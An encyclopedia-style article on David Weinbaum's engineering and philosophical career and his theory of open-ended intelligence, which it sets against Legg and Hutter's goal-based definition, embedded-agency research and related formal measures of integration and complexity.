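# David (Weaver) Weinbaum: career, writings and the theory of open-ended intelligence

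## From engineering to philosophy in Brussels

David R. Weinbaum, who goes by Weaver, is an electronics engineer turned philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). His best-known idea is open-ended intelligence, which he developed with the computer engineer Viktoras Veitas. They use "intelligence" to mean the self-organizing process in which agents and their goals take shape, whereas most definitions describe how well an existing agent achieves a goal.

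This outline of Weinbaum's engineering career comes from *David R. Weinbaum (Weaver), M.Sc*, a short biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. He was a senior research and development engineer and group leader in the Israeli army from 1981 to 1986, then a hardware and software engineer at the Weizmann Institute of Science until 1988. From 1988 to 1992 he led a development team at Mercury Interactive, an Israeli company that made software-testing tools and was later bought by Hewlett-Packard. He received a master's degree in electronics and computer engineering, magna cum laude, from Tel Aviv University in 1989.

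The 1988 starting date at Mercury is probably wrong, because the company did not yet exist. Globes' *Mercury founder Aryeh Finegold* dates its founding to 1989, in a small house in Or Yehuda. Amnon Landan, Mercury's chief executive, told The Wall Street Transcript in 1998 that "we started the company at the end of 1989". Weinbaum may have worked with the founders before then, but it is more likely that the biography is off by a year or so. Either way, he would have been one of Mercury's earliest engineers.

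There is no public account of the next seventeen years. In November 2009, Weinbaum, visiting from Caesarea, Israel, gave a seminar at the VUB. (The invitation has no year, but the weekday and the number of the seminar series fit only 2009.) His subject was already the mind. In *Thoughts on the future of human evolution*, he argued that human evolution is now a mental process rather than a biological or technological one, and that a person's identity is continually constructed, a process that produces the observer who seems to have been there all along. He also held that mind can detach itself from the conditions in which it arose, so its potential to evolve is virtually unbounded. The abstract contains no argument for that last step.

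The 2009 abstract mentions neither artificial intelligence nor Gilbert Simondon, the French philosopher on whom Weinbaum's later work relies most. But it ends by recommending "openness and freedom beyond utility" as a direction for the mind's evolution, and Weinbaum has expressed a distrust of usefulness as the measure of a mind in nearly everything he has written since.

### The Brussels setting

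Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the VUB, invited Weinbaum to that seminar. Weinbaum has spent almost all of his second career in three groups that Heylighen directs or helped to set up, and his papers list them in various combinations.

The oldest is the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA). According to CLEA's *Latest events*, it began in 1995 as a unit shared between faculties, at the urging of the Belgian philosopher Leo Apostel, who wanted to join the disciplines into one coherent worldview. It offers an interdisciplinary PhD, which gave an engineer a way into a doctorate that is mostly philosophy. In 2024 the VUB merged CLEA with its Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science and kept the CLEA name, with Heylighen as research director.

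Evolution, Complexity and Cognition (ECCO), as it has been called since 2004, is Heylighen's research group and is associated with CLEA. Complexity Explorer's *Evolution, Complexity, and Cognition Group (ECCO)* describes members on four continents, with backgrounds from physical science to the humanities, who share an interest in how organization emerges and evolves. CLEA's *Themes and research groups* explains that a large donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation later allowed CLEA to create the Global Brain Institute within its own framework. Weinbaum was a doctoral researcher at the institute.

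The global brain is the idea that people and machines linked by the internet form one distributed cognitive system. Even within the group, people differ on how literally to take this. CLEA calls it a "guiding metaphor". Heylighen goes further. In *Francis Heylighen*, his profile on the centre's site, he says humanity is undergoing a "metasystem transition", which would make the global brain a stage of evolution already under way. He uses the term for the appearance of a new level of organization in evolution, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms.

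Heylighen also writes in his profile that the building blocks of reality are interactions, not things, and that a system is a network of processes that keeps itself going. This metaphysics helps to explain why Weinbaum fitted in. He reached a similar position through French philosophy, and he uses it to ask where minds come from.

His first paper from this period, *A Framework for Scalable Cognition*, which he wrote alone, belongs to the global brain programme. It appeared in the proceedings of a 2012 conference on complex systems, with a subtitle about "the implementation of Global Brain models", and CLEA's *Global brain and the future information society* lists it among the representative publications. By 2015 he had turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for both AI able to do any intellectual task a human can and the research field that pursues it. *Open Ended Intelligence*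 (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) opens with a definition of the field. When he presented this work to ECCO in June 2016, before large language models, he contrasted AGI with "narrow" AI, which solves specific problems such as recognizing speech (Weinbaum, 2016, *Open ended Intelligence*). He granted that narrow AI had made impressive breakthroughs, but said that an understanding of general intelligence "remains elusive". He thought the trouble lay in conceiving of intelligence as a competence that an individual agent has in relation to a problem or goal fixed in advance.

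### The doctorate and the book

Weinbaum publicly defended his doctoral thesis on 9 March 2018 in the VUB's Faculty of Arts and Philosophy. His PhD is in interdisciplinary studies, which his CLEA staff profile, *Weaver D.R. Weinbaum*, lists as philosophy, psychology and science.

Weinbaum begins the abstract of his thesis, *Open-Ended Intelligence*, by asking, "How does thought begin? Where does the thinking subject come from?" He then asks what cognition is and how its objects arise. Much of cognitive science can leave these questions alone because it starts with a thinker and a world that are already separate and studies how they interact. Weinbaum wants to explain what happens before they separate.

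He first develops a metaphysics, drawn from Henri Bergson, Simondon and Gilles Deleuze, that puts individuation, the process by which an individual thing comes to be distinct from its surroundings, ahead of the individual. He then applies it, together with cybernetics, evolutionary "population thinking" and the enactive theory of cognition (in which a living thing brings forth its world by acting in it, rather than building an inner picture of it, as in other theories). From these he builds a framework of distributed cognition for studying complex systems while they are still changing. In the abstract he offers "conceptual tools" and mentions no experiment or computer model.

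No public source names the thesis's supervisor. The invitation to the defence gives the room, faculty and degree, but no supervisor or jury. The supervisor was probably Heylighen. In June 2018 he wrote on his older home page, *Francis Heylighen*, that he directed both ECCO and the Global Brain Institute and would soon direct CLEA as well. He also supervised Veitas, who defended a thesis on the same theory in June 2019. CLEA's announcement of that defence, *PhD defense Kabir Veitas "Synthetic Cognitive Development"*, credits open-ended intelligence to Veitas and Weinbaum together.

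The thesis became a book, *Open-Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum, 2022), which Bright Hall Publishing released in January 2022. It has 356 pages and a preface by Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who has taken up Weinbaum's ideas and who announced the book in his *Open-Ended Motivations*. The book's description closely follows the 2018 thesis abstract, except that it calls open-ended intelligence "experimental and generative" instead of "experimental and productive".

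In March 2023 Weinbaum gave a seminar whose announcement, CLEA's *Open ended intelligence in the light of Gilbert Simondon's philosophy of individuation*, begins with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 and calls for a deeper understanding of "the generative processes" behind them. The connection is looser than the shared word "generative" suggests, because Weinbaum is interested in the process that generates the thinking thing itself, not the text a chatbot generates. Most of the seminar explained Simondon's philosophy, and the programme ended with the question of what generative processes mean for AGI. A John Templeton Foundation grant on the origins of goal-directedness funded the seminar. That topic is close to Weinbaum's own problem of what produces goals if they are not given in advance.

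### Social systems and the School of Thinking

Apart from Veitas, Weinbaum's most frequent co-author is Marta Lenartowicz, a linguist and sociologist who joined CLEA in 2014. They write about social systems, and organizations above all, and their claim is a strong one. Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen, in *Social systems*, hold that these are "concrete, non-metaphorical, cognitive agents" living in environments they have made for themselves. (Petter Braathen, the third author, was due to speak in the same seminar series eight days after Weinbaum in 2009, on social systems and paradox.)

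The argument combines three theories. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a social system consists of communications, each of which prompts further ones, and that the people who talk and write are part of its surroundings. Enactive theory describes cognition in a way that does not depend on a brain. Simondon's theory of individuation explains how a series of communications could become distinct enough to count as an individual. On the combined account, an organization is a cognitive agent in its own right. A companion paper, *The Individuation of Social Systems* (Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen, 2016), describes its framework as one that "radically deemphasizes the role of individual human agents" in both forming and maintaining a social system.

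Whether "non-metaphorical" is justified depends on the enactive account of cognition. Someone who thinks that cognition needs a nervous system, or experience, can agree that memos at a company provoke more memos and still deny that the company knows anything. A reader who accepts the account will find the global brain less exotic, since smaller cognitive systems with people as their medium would already be all around us. The VUB's research portal lists 13 citations of *Social systems*, a modest number. Weinbaum and Lenartowicz have returned to the subject at least twice, in joint works from 2020 and 2021 listed in *Marta Lenartowicz*, her entry in FRIS, the Flemish research register.

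The later of these is a chapter in a book the two edited for the School of Thinking, a one-year postgraduate programme that CLEA has hosted since 2019. CLEA's *The Practice of Thinking* presents the school as a place for people of all professions to improve how they think. In their introduction to the volume, Lenartowicz and Weinbaum (2021) compare ordinary thought to farming, saying that people settled down because it was safer and their minds settled too. They concede that settled habits of thought are, on average, extremely successful, but object that such habits harden into dogma. They want students to practise thinking without deciding in advance what it is for, and write that harnessing the extraordinary to "preconceived utilitarian ends" already betrays it. This turns the 2009 theme of freedom beyond utility into a teaching policy. It also leaves the school with an awkward problem,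 which the editors half acknowledge when they imagine the reader asking whether anyone can do anything with the idea. They reply that they intend to research extraordinary thinking and its impact.

Weinbaum teaches two parts of the programme, according to VUB's *Your study programme*: Beautiful Minds, a course on appreciating remarkable minds roughly as one appreciates works of art, and Game Thinking, a six-hour module. He also wrote chapters with these titles for the book. School of Thinking's *Provisional Programme*, the 2025–26 timetable, lists his sessions on 8 January, 6 March and 29 May 2026. These are the most recent traces of his work, and there is no sign of a new publication from 2025 or 2026. The school takes students every second year, and the next intake is in 2027/28, according to CLEA's *School of Thinking open door session* (2025).

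He is now an affiliated researcher at CLEA. The profile describes him as a "free thinker and researcher" with interests ranging from cybernetics and the theory of evolution to Tantric teachings, Butoh dance and the Absurd. He shared a panel with Veitas and Ann Nowé, the head of the VUB's AI lab, at CLEA's public symposium *Transgression, Intelligences and the Noosphere*, where the organizers described him as a "computer engineer and philosopher".

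### Main publications

Four of the works below have nearly the same title and are easy to confuse. The journal article first appeared as a preprint in May 2015. *Open-Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2016) is a separate ten-page conference paper. Weinbaum alone wrote the thesis and the book. Dates for the papers he wrote with Veitas come from *Viktoras Veitas* (FRIS).

| Year | Title | Co-authors | Venue |
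| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | *A Framework for Scalable Cognition* | none | Proceedings of the European Conference on Complex Systems 2012 |
| 2015 | *A World of Views* | Veitas | *The End of the Beginning*, edited by Ben and Ted Goertzel |
| 2016 | *Open ended intelligence: the individuation of intelligent agents* | Veitas | Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence |
| 2016 | *Open-Ended Intelligence* | Veitas | Artificial General Intelligence (AGI 2016), conference proceedings |
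| 2016 | *Social systems: complex adaptive loci of cognition* | Lenartowicz, Braathen | Emergence: Complexity and Organization |
| 2016 | *The Individuation of Social Systems* | Lenartowicz, Braathen | Procedia Computer Science |
| 2017 | *Synthetic Cognitive Development* | Veitas | European Physical Journal Special Topics |
| 2017 | *Living Cognitive Society* | Veitas | Technological Forecasting and Social Change |
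| 2018 | *Open-Ended Intelligence* | none | PhD thesis, VUB |
| 2021 | *The Practice of Thinking* | Lenartowicz (co-editor) | Academia Press |
| 2022 | *Open-Ended Intelligence* | none | Bright Hall Publishing |

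## Individuation and the case against defining intelligence by goals

In most of these works, Weinbaum builds on Simondon's idea that the process that forms a thing is more basic than the thing.

Explanations of how something came to exist usually begin with other things that already exist. Weinbaum (2016), in *Spooky Action at No Distance*, gives the example of the Earth, which astrophysicists explain with a star, some other starting conditions and a theory of how planets form. This explains one finished individual in terms of others, and Weinbaum thinks ordinary reasoning always does this. Simondon instead started with individuation and treated the individual as only a relatively stable phase of it.

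Weinbaum took from Deleuze a way of applying this to minds. Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience. Kant replied that experience needs a subject already equipped with categories such as space and time. In their 2015 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas ask where such a subject would come from. They adopt Deleuze's answer, which starts from a field that contains neither subjects nor objects and explains how both arise.

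### How individuation works

Their main illustration is two people having an argument. The argument is metastable while it lasts, meaning that it holds together for now but could still change. One person may suddenly see the other's point, or the quarrel may get worse. The two are arguing because they see a situation differently but have to act in it together. This incompatibility gives rise to "intensities", differences that drive change. Here, the intensities are each person's desire to hold on to a conviction and change the other's mind. If they agree on something, the intensity drops and they gain a shared position that both will support in future. If they discover that they are further apart than they thought, the intensity rises and they may come to blows, which also ends the argument.

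The mechanism is transduction, which Weinbaum and Veitas write as a chain:

S1 → O1 → S2 → O2 → S3 → …

Each S is a structure and each O is an operation. A structure limits which operations can come next, and an operation turns the current structure into one of a limited number of new ones. In the argument, whatever the two people have agreed so far is a structure, and their next exchange is an operation on it. The sequence can be close to random at first, but later some structures and operations start to recur and constrain each other. At that point an individual has formed, though it may still fall apart. A program that rewrites itself is similar, because its code changes its data and, since the code is also stored as data, the data can change the code.

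In ordinary self-organization, a system settles into a low point of a fixed landscape of possibilities, whereas in individuation the landscape can also change, including the number of variables needed to describe the system.

They conclude that nobody can deduce the outcome of individuation, or infer it from earlier cases, because every incompatibility is unique. This is too strong. Later in the same paper they write that when buyers and sellers haggle across a large market, the information they exchange will eventually reduce or remove differences in the price of the same good. They count this process as individuation, yet their prediction is a reasonable generalization from earlier cases.

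The argument example also shows less than Weinbaum and Veitas need. Both people have convictions and a wish to win before they start talking, so the example shows a relationship forming between individuals, not individuals forming where there were none. Similarly, the program has an author, and even the embryo they mention starts as a cell inside an egg or a womb. Since Weinbaum and Veitas hold that every individual is an assemblage of smaller ones, they can reply that earlier individuation produced these starting points too. That reply still leaves them without an example of the field without subjects or objects from which the theory is supposed to begin.

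An assemblage is a network of different elements whose relations have become stable enough for it to count as an individual. Each element has fairly fixed properties but an open-ended set of capacities, because what it can do depends on what it meets. Surgeons can replace a joint or a limb with an artificial one, which suggests that even the parts of a body belong together contingently, not by logical necessity. Weinbaum and Veitas use the distinction between properties and capacities to restate the disagreement over intelligence. The usual definitions treat intelligence as a property of an agent, while Weinbaum and Veitas treat it as a capacity, so nobody can list in advance everything it includes.

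In cognition, individuation takes the form of sense-making, which brings forth distinctions, objects and relations. Weinbaum and Veitas take the term from enactive theory but change its meaning. For enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo, a living thing makes sense of its surroundings by evaluating what they mean for its own continued existence, so a self-maintaining thing must already exist. Weinbaum and Veitas say that sense-making starts earlier and helps to produce that thing. They accept the odd consequence that at this stage "there is still no one for whom sense is being made". An enactivist could fairly answer that a process that makes sense for no one is just pattern formation.

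### Two applications outside cognition

Weinbaum has also applied this metaphysics in papers he wrote alone. In *Complexity and the Philosophy of Becoming*, published online in 2014, he concludes that Deleuze's concepts describe complex systems better than the usual ones do, because they start from change and difference instead of fixed entities.

*Spooky Action at No Distance* is about quantum entanglement. Two entangled particles have a joint state that physicists cannot split into a separate state for each. Measurements on them show correlations too strong for any theory in which each particle carries its own definite properties and nothing acts instantly at a distance. Weinbaum, following the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, compares this to drawing balls from an urn. If someone draws 100 balls and reports that 60 are wooden, 75 are red and 32 are both, the report must be mistaken, because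 it implies that 103 balls are wooden or red. Quantum measurements can break rules of this kind without any mistake because nobody knows how to measure all the relevant properties on the same sample.

Weinbaum's solution is to treat the pair as a single system until it is measured. The system extends through space but is undivided, so there is no distance within it for an influence to cross. Measurement individuates it into two things.

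This removes the "spooky action", but it is a redescription. Weinbaum does not change the predictions of quantum theory, and he says that individuation supplies no physical mechanism. He complains that hidden-variable theories, which give the particles extra properties that quantum theory omits, merely restate the puzzle, but the same complaint applies to his own account. He also grants that entangled particles often have separate masses and charges, which makes them two things in some respects and one in others.

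### The definition they reject

The goal-based definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves that environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one rather complex environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that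 no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

The case that Weinbaum and Veitas make against this comes down to four steps:

1. The definition takes for granted an agent with a boundary, an environment, goals, and the agent's abilities.
2. Some process must have produced these.
3. That process is itself intelligent.
4. So the definition covers only part of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter could accept most of what the critics say about these assumptions. They write that their framework describes only the roles of agent and environment, not how either works. They put rewards in the environment for convenience, but agree that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world.

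Weinbaum and Veitas's objection to a given environment is weaker than it looks, because the formula fixes only the rule by which the environment responds. They write that the agent cannot change the environment, only discover how it behaves and responds. Under a fixed rule, though, an agent's actions can transform everything that happens afterwards, much as people transform the Earth without altering the laws of physics.

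### Does it matter where agents come from?

Something must have produced agents and their goals, but it isn't clear why a definition of competence should mention it. We can define a horse's speed without explaining how horses evolved. The formula also already accounts for some development, since an agent's total reward depends partly on how much it earns while it is still learning.

The argument depends on the claim that the formative process is itself intelligent. Weinbaum and Veitas defend this claim mostly by pointing to evolution. They say that organisms are intelligent because they embody highly optimized solutions to problems, and that the process that gave rise to them deserves the name of general intelligence "more than anything else". But a process can produce something intelligent without being intelligent, just as a factory can make fast cars without being fast. A better reason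 to call evolution intelligent is that it finds good solutions to hard problems, though that is the ordinary standard of problem-solving. Weinbaum and Veitas partly concede this when they say that they do not depart radically from the idea of intelligence as a capacity for solving problems. In their version, the problem becomes apparent only afterwards, when someone looks at the solution.

The criticism still has some merit. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might in some abstract sense be intelligent without having a goal, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Evolution has no goal, yet it has observable results and practical consequences, including the existence of humans.

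### The universal goal

Weinbaum and Veitas reject the idea of defending the standard definition by making the goal as general as possible to avoid the partiality of particular goals. They say that this "universal goal" would be absurd, because any sequence of actions that serves one part of it would harm another. An agent needs a perspective, which only a definite goal gives it.

This is true of a single agent pursuing every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter's definition does not require that. Each environment has its own rewards, and the agent faces the environments separately. It might have to win at a game in one and lose at the same game in another. If it can tell from the rewards which one it is in, it can do well in both. The formula averages the results, but no agent has to pursue that average as a goal.

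A related objection is stronger. The idea behind the "No Free Lunch" theorem is that if all environments counted equally, an agent's gains in some would cancel out its losses in others, and no agent would score higher than another. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight. The reply works, but it means that the measure does reflect a perspective, a preference for simplicity that its designers chose in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas would have made a better case by pressing that point.

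### Where values come from

In the standard view, an agent's goal determines what it values. Enactivists hold that a living thing generates its own values, but they treat the preservation of its identity as the basic one. Weinbaum and Veitas reject both views and hold that individuation produces values along with everything else. Before there are individuals, there are only "proto-values", which may conflict. Some of these stabilize, and an identity is then only a set of variables, such as body temperature, that stay within a certain range.

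Their example is again the market, where many separate negotiations settle the price of a good. A price can emerge without anyone choosing it, but the buyers already want the good and the sellers already want money. The example shows new values forming out of old ones, which Legg and Hutter would have no reason to deny.

Legg and Hutter also point out a difficulty with their own framework. If an agent had complete control over its rewards, it could give itself the maximum all the time, and the measure would become meaningless. A theory in which goals form along the way needs a way to tell a worthwhile new goal from a trivial one. Weinbaum and Veitas use coordination for this. In the measure they sketch, a collection of agents scores well if its members affect one another while still behaving differently, and they call a collection whose members act entirely independently "stupid". This is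 sensible enough, but it fixes coordination as a standard in advance, which is what they objected to in the case of goals.

### Rivers, galaxies and the word "intelligence"

Weinbaum and Veitas attribute some intelligence, usually limited, to galaxies, rivers, chemical compounds, weather systems, buildings and wars. Their measure excludes only total disorder, in which the elements have nothing to do with one another, and total uniformity, in which the whole is so tightly bound that it has few or no different states. Almost everything in the universe falls between these extremes.

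They say they are interested in cognitive systems, which would narrow what counts as intelligent. But they also see no merit in a sharp line between cognitive systems and other systems, so the restriction does not hold. And if a river counts as intelligent, the finding that evolution is intelligent is less informative.

A word other than "intelligence" might better suit what Weinbaum describes. Gaian Systems' *CCI 1.2. The Problem with Intelligence*, an essay on theories of living systems, distinguishes cognition, the basic capacity to register an environment, from intelligence, which involves understanding, forethought and choice. Much of what Weinbaum describes would fit under "cognition", and the simplest cases under "self-organization". With these terms, he could no longer claim that the standard definition of intelligence is incomplete, but his account of how agents form would not change.

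In the paper, Weinbaum and Veitas waver on how much they are claiming. They repeatedly describe their concept as "complementary" to the standard one, in which case the two can coexist, with the standard concept covering what an agent can do and theirs covering how agents arise. Elsewhere they announce a paradigm shift and criticize a "problem solving dogma". The modest claim is right, but the stronger one holds only if the process that forms agents is intelligent in a sense that does not already assume their theory, and they have not shown that it is.

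### The same complaint from inside AI

Researchers with no interest in Simondon have also objected to the sharp line between agent and environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call AIXI "dualistic" and illustrate the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen and a controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. AIXI describes agents like Alexei, and there is no comparable theory for agents like Emmy. Weinbaum and Veitas published their version of this objection in 2015. Orseau and Ring had already published an embedded form of AIXI in 2012, which *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) cites.

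Demski and Garrabrant keep the goals and look for mathematics that would let an embedded agent pursue them. They worry that Emmy might change her original goals in undesirable ways as she improves herself. For Weinbaum, by contrast, a change of goals may be the process of becoming intelligent.

Later formal work supports part of the 2015 paper. Weinbaum and Veitas claimed that the standard definition excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents. This is wrong as stated, because a computable environment can contain any number of computable agents, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies a case where they are right. AIXI considers only environments of a certain computable kind, and AIXI itself is not of that kind. If AIXI shares a world with another AIXI, the true environment is not among those it considers, so the usual proofs that it performs well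 no longer apply. *The World Is Bigger!* avoids the split between agent and world by defining an environment that can simulate the agent within a finite part of itself.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on arbitrary prior choices, including what to count as an individual and which variables to use in deciding where its actions come from. This is a problem for Weinbaum and Veitas, who hold that an assemblage's individuality depends only on the relations among its elements, not on an outside observer. If individuality depends on a frame, so does the point at which individuation has produced anything.

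### "Open-endedness" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use a similar term for something else. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. "Novel" means that, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict will always come later. "Learnable" means that seeing more of the past makes later products easier to predict. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it stays surprising but isn't learnable, because the earlier noise doesn't help the observer predict what comes next.

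The first example Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. People had given it a single goal, winning at Go. So a system can be open-ended in this sense and still have the fixed game, boundary and goal that Weinbaum and Veitas object to. The definition also requires an observer, whereas Weinbaum's process is supposed to come before observers. Both ideas do rule out mere noise and mere repetition.

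Weinbaum came closest to discussing machine learning in his March 2023 seminar on generative AI and Simondon. In the announcement, CLEA describes open-ended intelligence as "generative by nature" and as prior to any intelligence that has already taken shape. Training a model such as ChatGPT is an awkward case for the theory. The model gains many abilities that nobody specified individually, which looks like individuation. But engineers choose the training objective beforehand, and for a language model this is at first to predict text, whereas Weinbaum calls open-ended intelligence "neither purposeful or predictive" in the abstract of his thesis.

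### Forming problems and solving them

In their 2015 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas write that general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem" but with forming or identifying the problems to solve. This claim is easier than the paper's others to compare with what AI has done since.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements of AI systems, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. People had posed both problems, which fits the view that forming problems is a separate ability. But the systems got further on them than the specialists had, which counts against the word "never". It would be strange to refuse to call that intelligence because the question came from outside, since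 human mathematicians also spend much of their time on other people's conjectures.

A less clear-cut item on the list is an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It identified its own problems in the sense that nobody had told it where the flaws were, but people had already decided what counts as a flaw and why it matters. Weinbaum and Veitas mean more by identifying problems than finding new instances of a known kind.

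*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with Genewein and other colleagues, still treats the theory behind AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. One of the four routes to superintelligence it describes is closer to Weinbaum's interests, since superintelligence might emerge from large collectives of interacting agents. But the paper would still judge such a collective by what it can do.

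A harder test would be whether an AI system can ask a new question that experts then find worth pursuing. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, whom Gaian Systems quotes, require even more of a truly general AI. They say it would have to find and refine its own goals without human help, and that to do this it must first be capable of wanting something.

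## The work with Viktoras Veitas

Weinbaum developed the theory of open-ended intelligence with Viktoras Veitas, who also goes by Kabir Veitas. In 2007, at ISM University of Management and Economics in Lithuania, Veitas wrote a local government case study on using systems thinking to improve business conditions in the city of Šiauliai. By 2014 he and Weinbaum were both at the Global Brain Institute. Two of their joint papers carry a note that the authors contributed equally, so it is hard to tell who had which idea. The philosophy probably came from Weinbaum, whom Veitas thanks in his doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), for introducing him to the philosophy of individuation.

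### How they got to the 2015 paper

Their 2014 work starts from more ordinary ideas about intelligence. In *A World of Views*, a book chapter on the future of society, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) say that an intelligent agent builds models of its environment and acts on them, and that better models help it anticipate what will happen.

In the essay *Cognitive Development of the Web* (August 2014), Veitas and Weinbaum define intelligence as a progressive making sense of oneself, others and the universe. They take its expansion as their basic value, which determines what is good for individuals and groups. They already cite Simondon, but for simplicity they start with an existing agent. The agent is cognitive if it selects which events matter and what to do about them, and if its own state affects the selection. They add that its actions follow a goal or a criterion of fitness. An electron in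 an electromagnetic field selects nothing, so it isn't cognitive, while a thermostat just about qualifies. They exclude a pocket calculator, which looks like a mistake, because what it displays when someone presses "=" depends on what it has stored from earlier key presses. Nine months later they rejected both the need for a goal and the sharp boundary between what is cognitive and what isn't.

*Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) starts from Jean Piaget's stages of child development and from cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. In Weinbaum and Veitas's scheme, a mind with little dissonance develops predictably. When dissonance is high, the mind could develop in many ways and may settle into a more complex way of understanding things. To extend this scheme to societies and machines, they later equate dissonance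 with entropy, or uncertainty about a system's state. That equation is doubtful, because someone waiting for a coin to land is uncertain but has no conflicting beliefs.

The December 2014 paper is also more moderate about values than the 2015 one. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that any concrete model has to start with some "innate values", and they cite a simulated nervous system that acquired new values when these predicted behaviour related to the innate ones. They insist only that the general theory isn't tied to a particular starting set. This is easier to defend than the later claim that values emerge from a state without any, and anyone building such a system would have to start with some values.

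The 2015 paper keeps the model, drops most of the psychology and puts the criticism of goals first. Weinbaum and Veitas turned it into a conference paper and a journal article the following year, and then applied the model to society.

### Layers of agents

The model begins with a population of varied agents that affect one another. The agents don't need goals. Weinbaum and Veitas require only that what an agent does to others depends at least partly on what others do to it, since otherwise no agent could adjust to another.

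Some of the agents form groups that hold together well enough to act as units. These groups are the agents of the next layer up, where they can combine again, and each original agent is itself a group from the layer below. A new layer can appear whenever a new kind of unit becomes common and varied enough to combine, as happened with new species and with mobile devices. Higher layers generally change more slowly than lower ones. Larger groups rarely form unless the lower units are fairly stable.

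Adjacent layers influence each other. Stable units limit which groups can form from them, and a higher layer makes some units more common by using them often. Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a person under social pressure. The stress affects organs and then cells, a cell may mutate and become cancerous, and the disease may eventually leave the person disabled and in need of care.

Within a layer, a group's boundary starts by accident, because in almost any network some agents happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest. A rule in the model then strengthens these clusters by making agents interact more often the more closely their states already correlate. This resembles Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. The model relies heavily on this rule, which Weinbaum and Veitas built in themselves, although they later write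 that the tendency to form recurring patterns "is not given a priori".

A fully formed individual has what enactivists call operational closure, meaning that every process in it depends on some other process in the system and helps to sustain another. Such a system has a stable identity and resists change.

Weinbaum and Veitas call the state between these two "fluid identity". The system stays closed most of the time, but the closure keeps changing. Each version shares most of its parts with the one before, yet after many steps the system may be completely different. A band that replaces one member at a time is a rough illustration. Weinbaum and Veitas think that most real things are like this and that a fixed identity is only the case where change is very slow. They also think intelligence grows in this state, because new distinctions can arise and connect with old ones.

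Agents become coordinated in two ways. They can change their links, as when people in a multilingual crowd drift towards those who speak their own language. They can also change their behaviour by restricting what they or others do. The second way needs feedback, because if A changes B and no effect ever comes back to A, the change happens only once and no lasting pattern forms.

### The formulas

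In two appendices to the 2015 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas adapt measures that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed for brains. They all use entropy, H, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The integration of a population P is the sum of its agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

$$I(P) = \sum_i H(p_i) - H(P)$$

This is zero if the agents are independent, and it rises as their states become correlated.

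The cluster index is a test of whether a subset X stands out from the rest of the population. It divides the subset's integration by the mutual information between X and everything else, which is how much the state of one reveals about the state of the other:

$$MI(X, P-X) = H(X) + H(P-X) - H(P)$$

$$CI(X) = \frac{I(X)}{MI(X, P-X)}$$

A value far above 1 should indicate a distinct cluster, and a value of 1 or less should indicate none.

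Operational complexity is meant to capture how many different things the population can do. For each size k, up to half of the M agents, the formula takes every subset of that size, finds its mutual information with the rest, and averages the results. It then adds up the averages:

$$OC(P) = \sum_{k=1}^{M/2} \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{|X|=k} MI(X, P-X)$$

Here N_k is the number of subsets of size k.

Finally, the open-ended intelligence of the population at time t is some function of the two:

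$$Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}(I_t(P), OC_t(P))$$

The authors never specify F. They say only that it should balance integration against complexity.

For example, suppose four agents each have two equally likely states, so that their separate entropies add up to 4 bits. The agents could be independent, or all four could always be in the same state. They could also form two pairs, where the members of each pair always agree but the pairs are independent of each other.

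| Population | Entropy H(P) | Integration I(P) | Operational complexity OC(P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four independent agents | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two matched pairs | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Four identical copies | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The 2.33 is the sum of two averages, one for single agents and one for pairs. Each agent shares 1 bit with the other three, because its partner is among them, so the first average is 1. There are six ways to pick two agents. Two of these pick a matched pair, which shares nothing with the other pair, and four pick one agent from each pair, which share 2 bits with the remaining two. The second average is therefore 8/6, or about 1.33.

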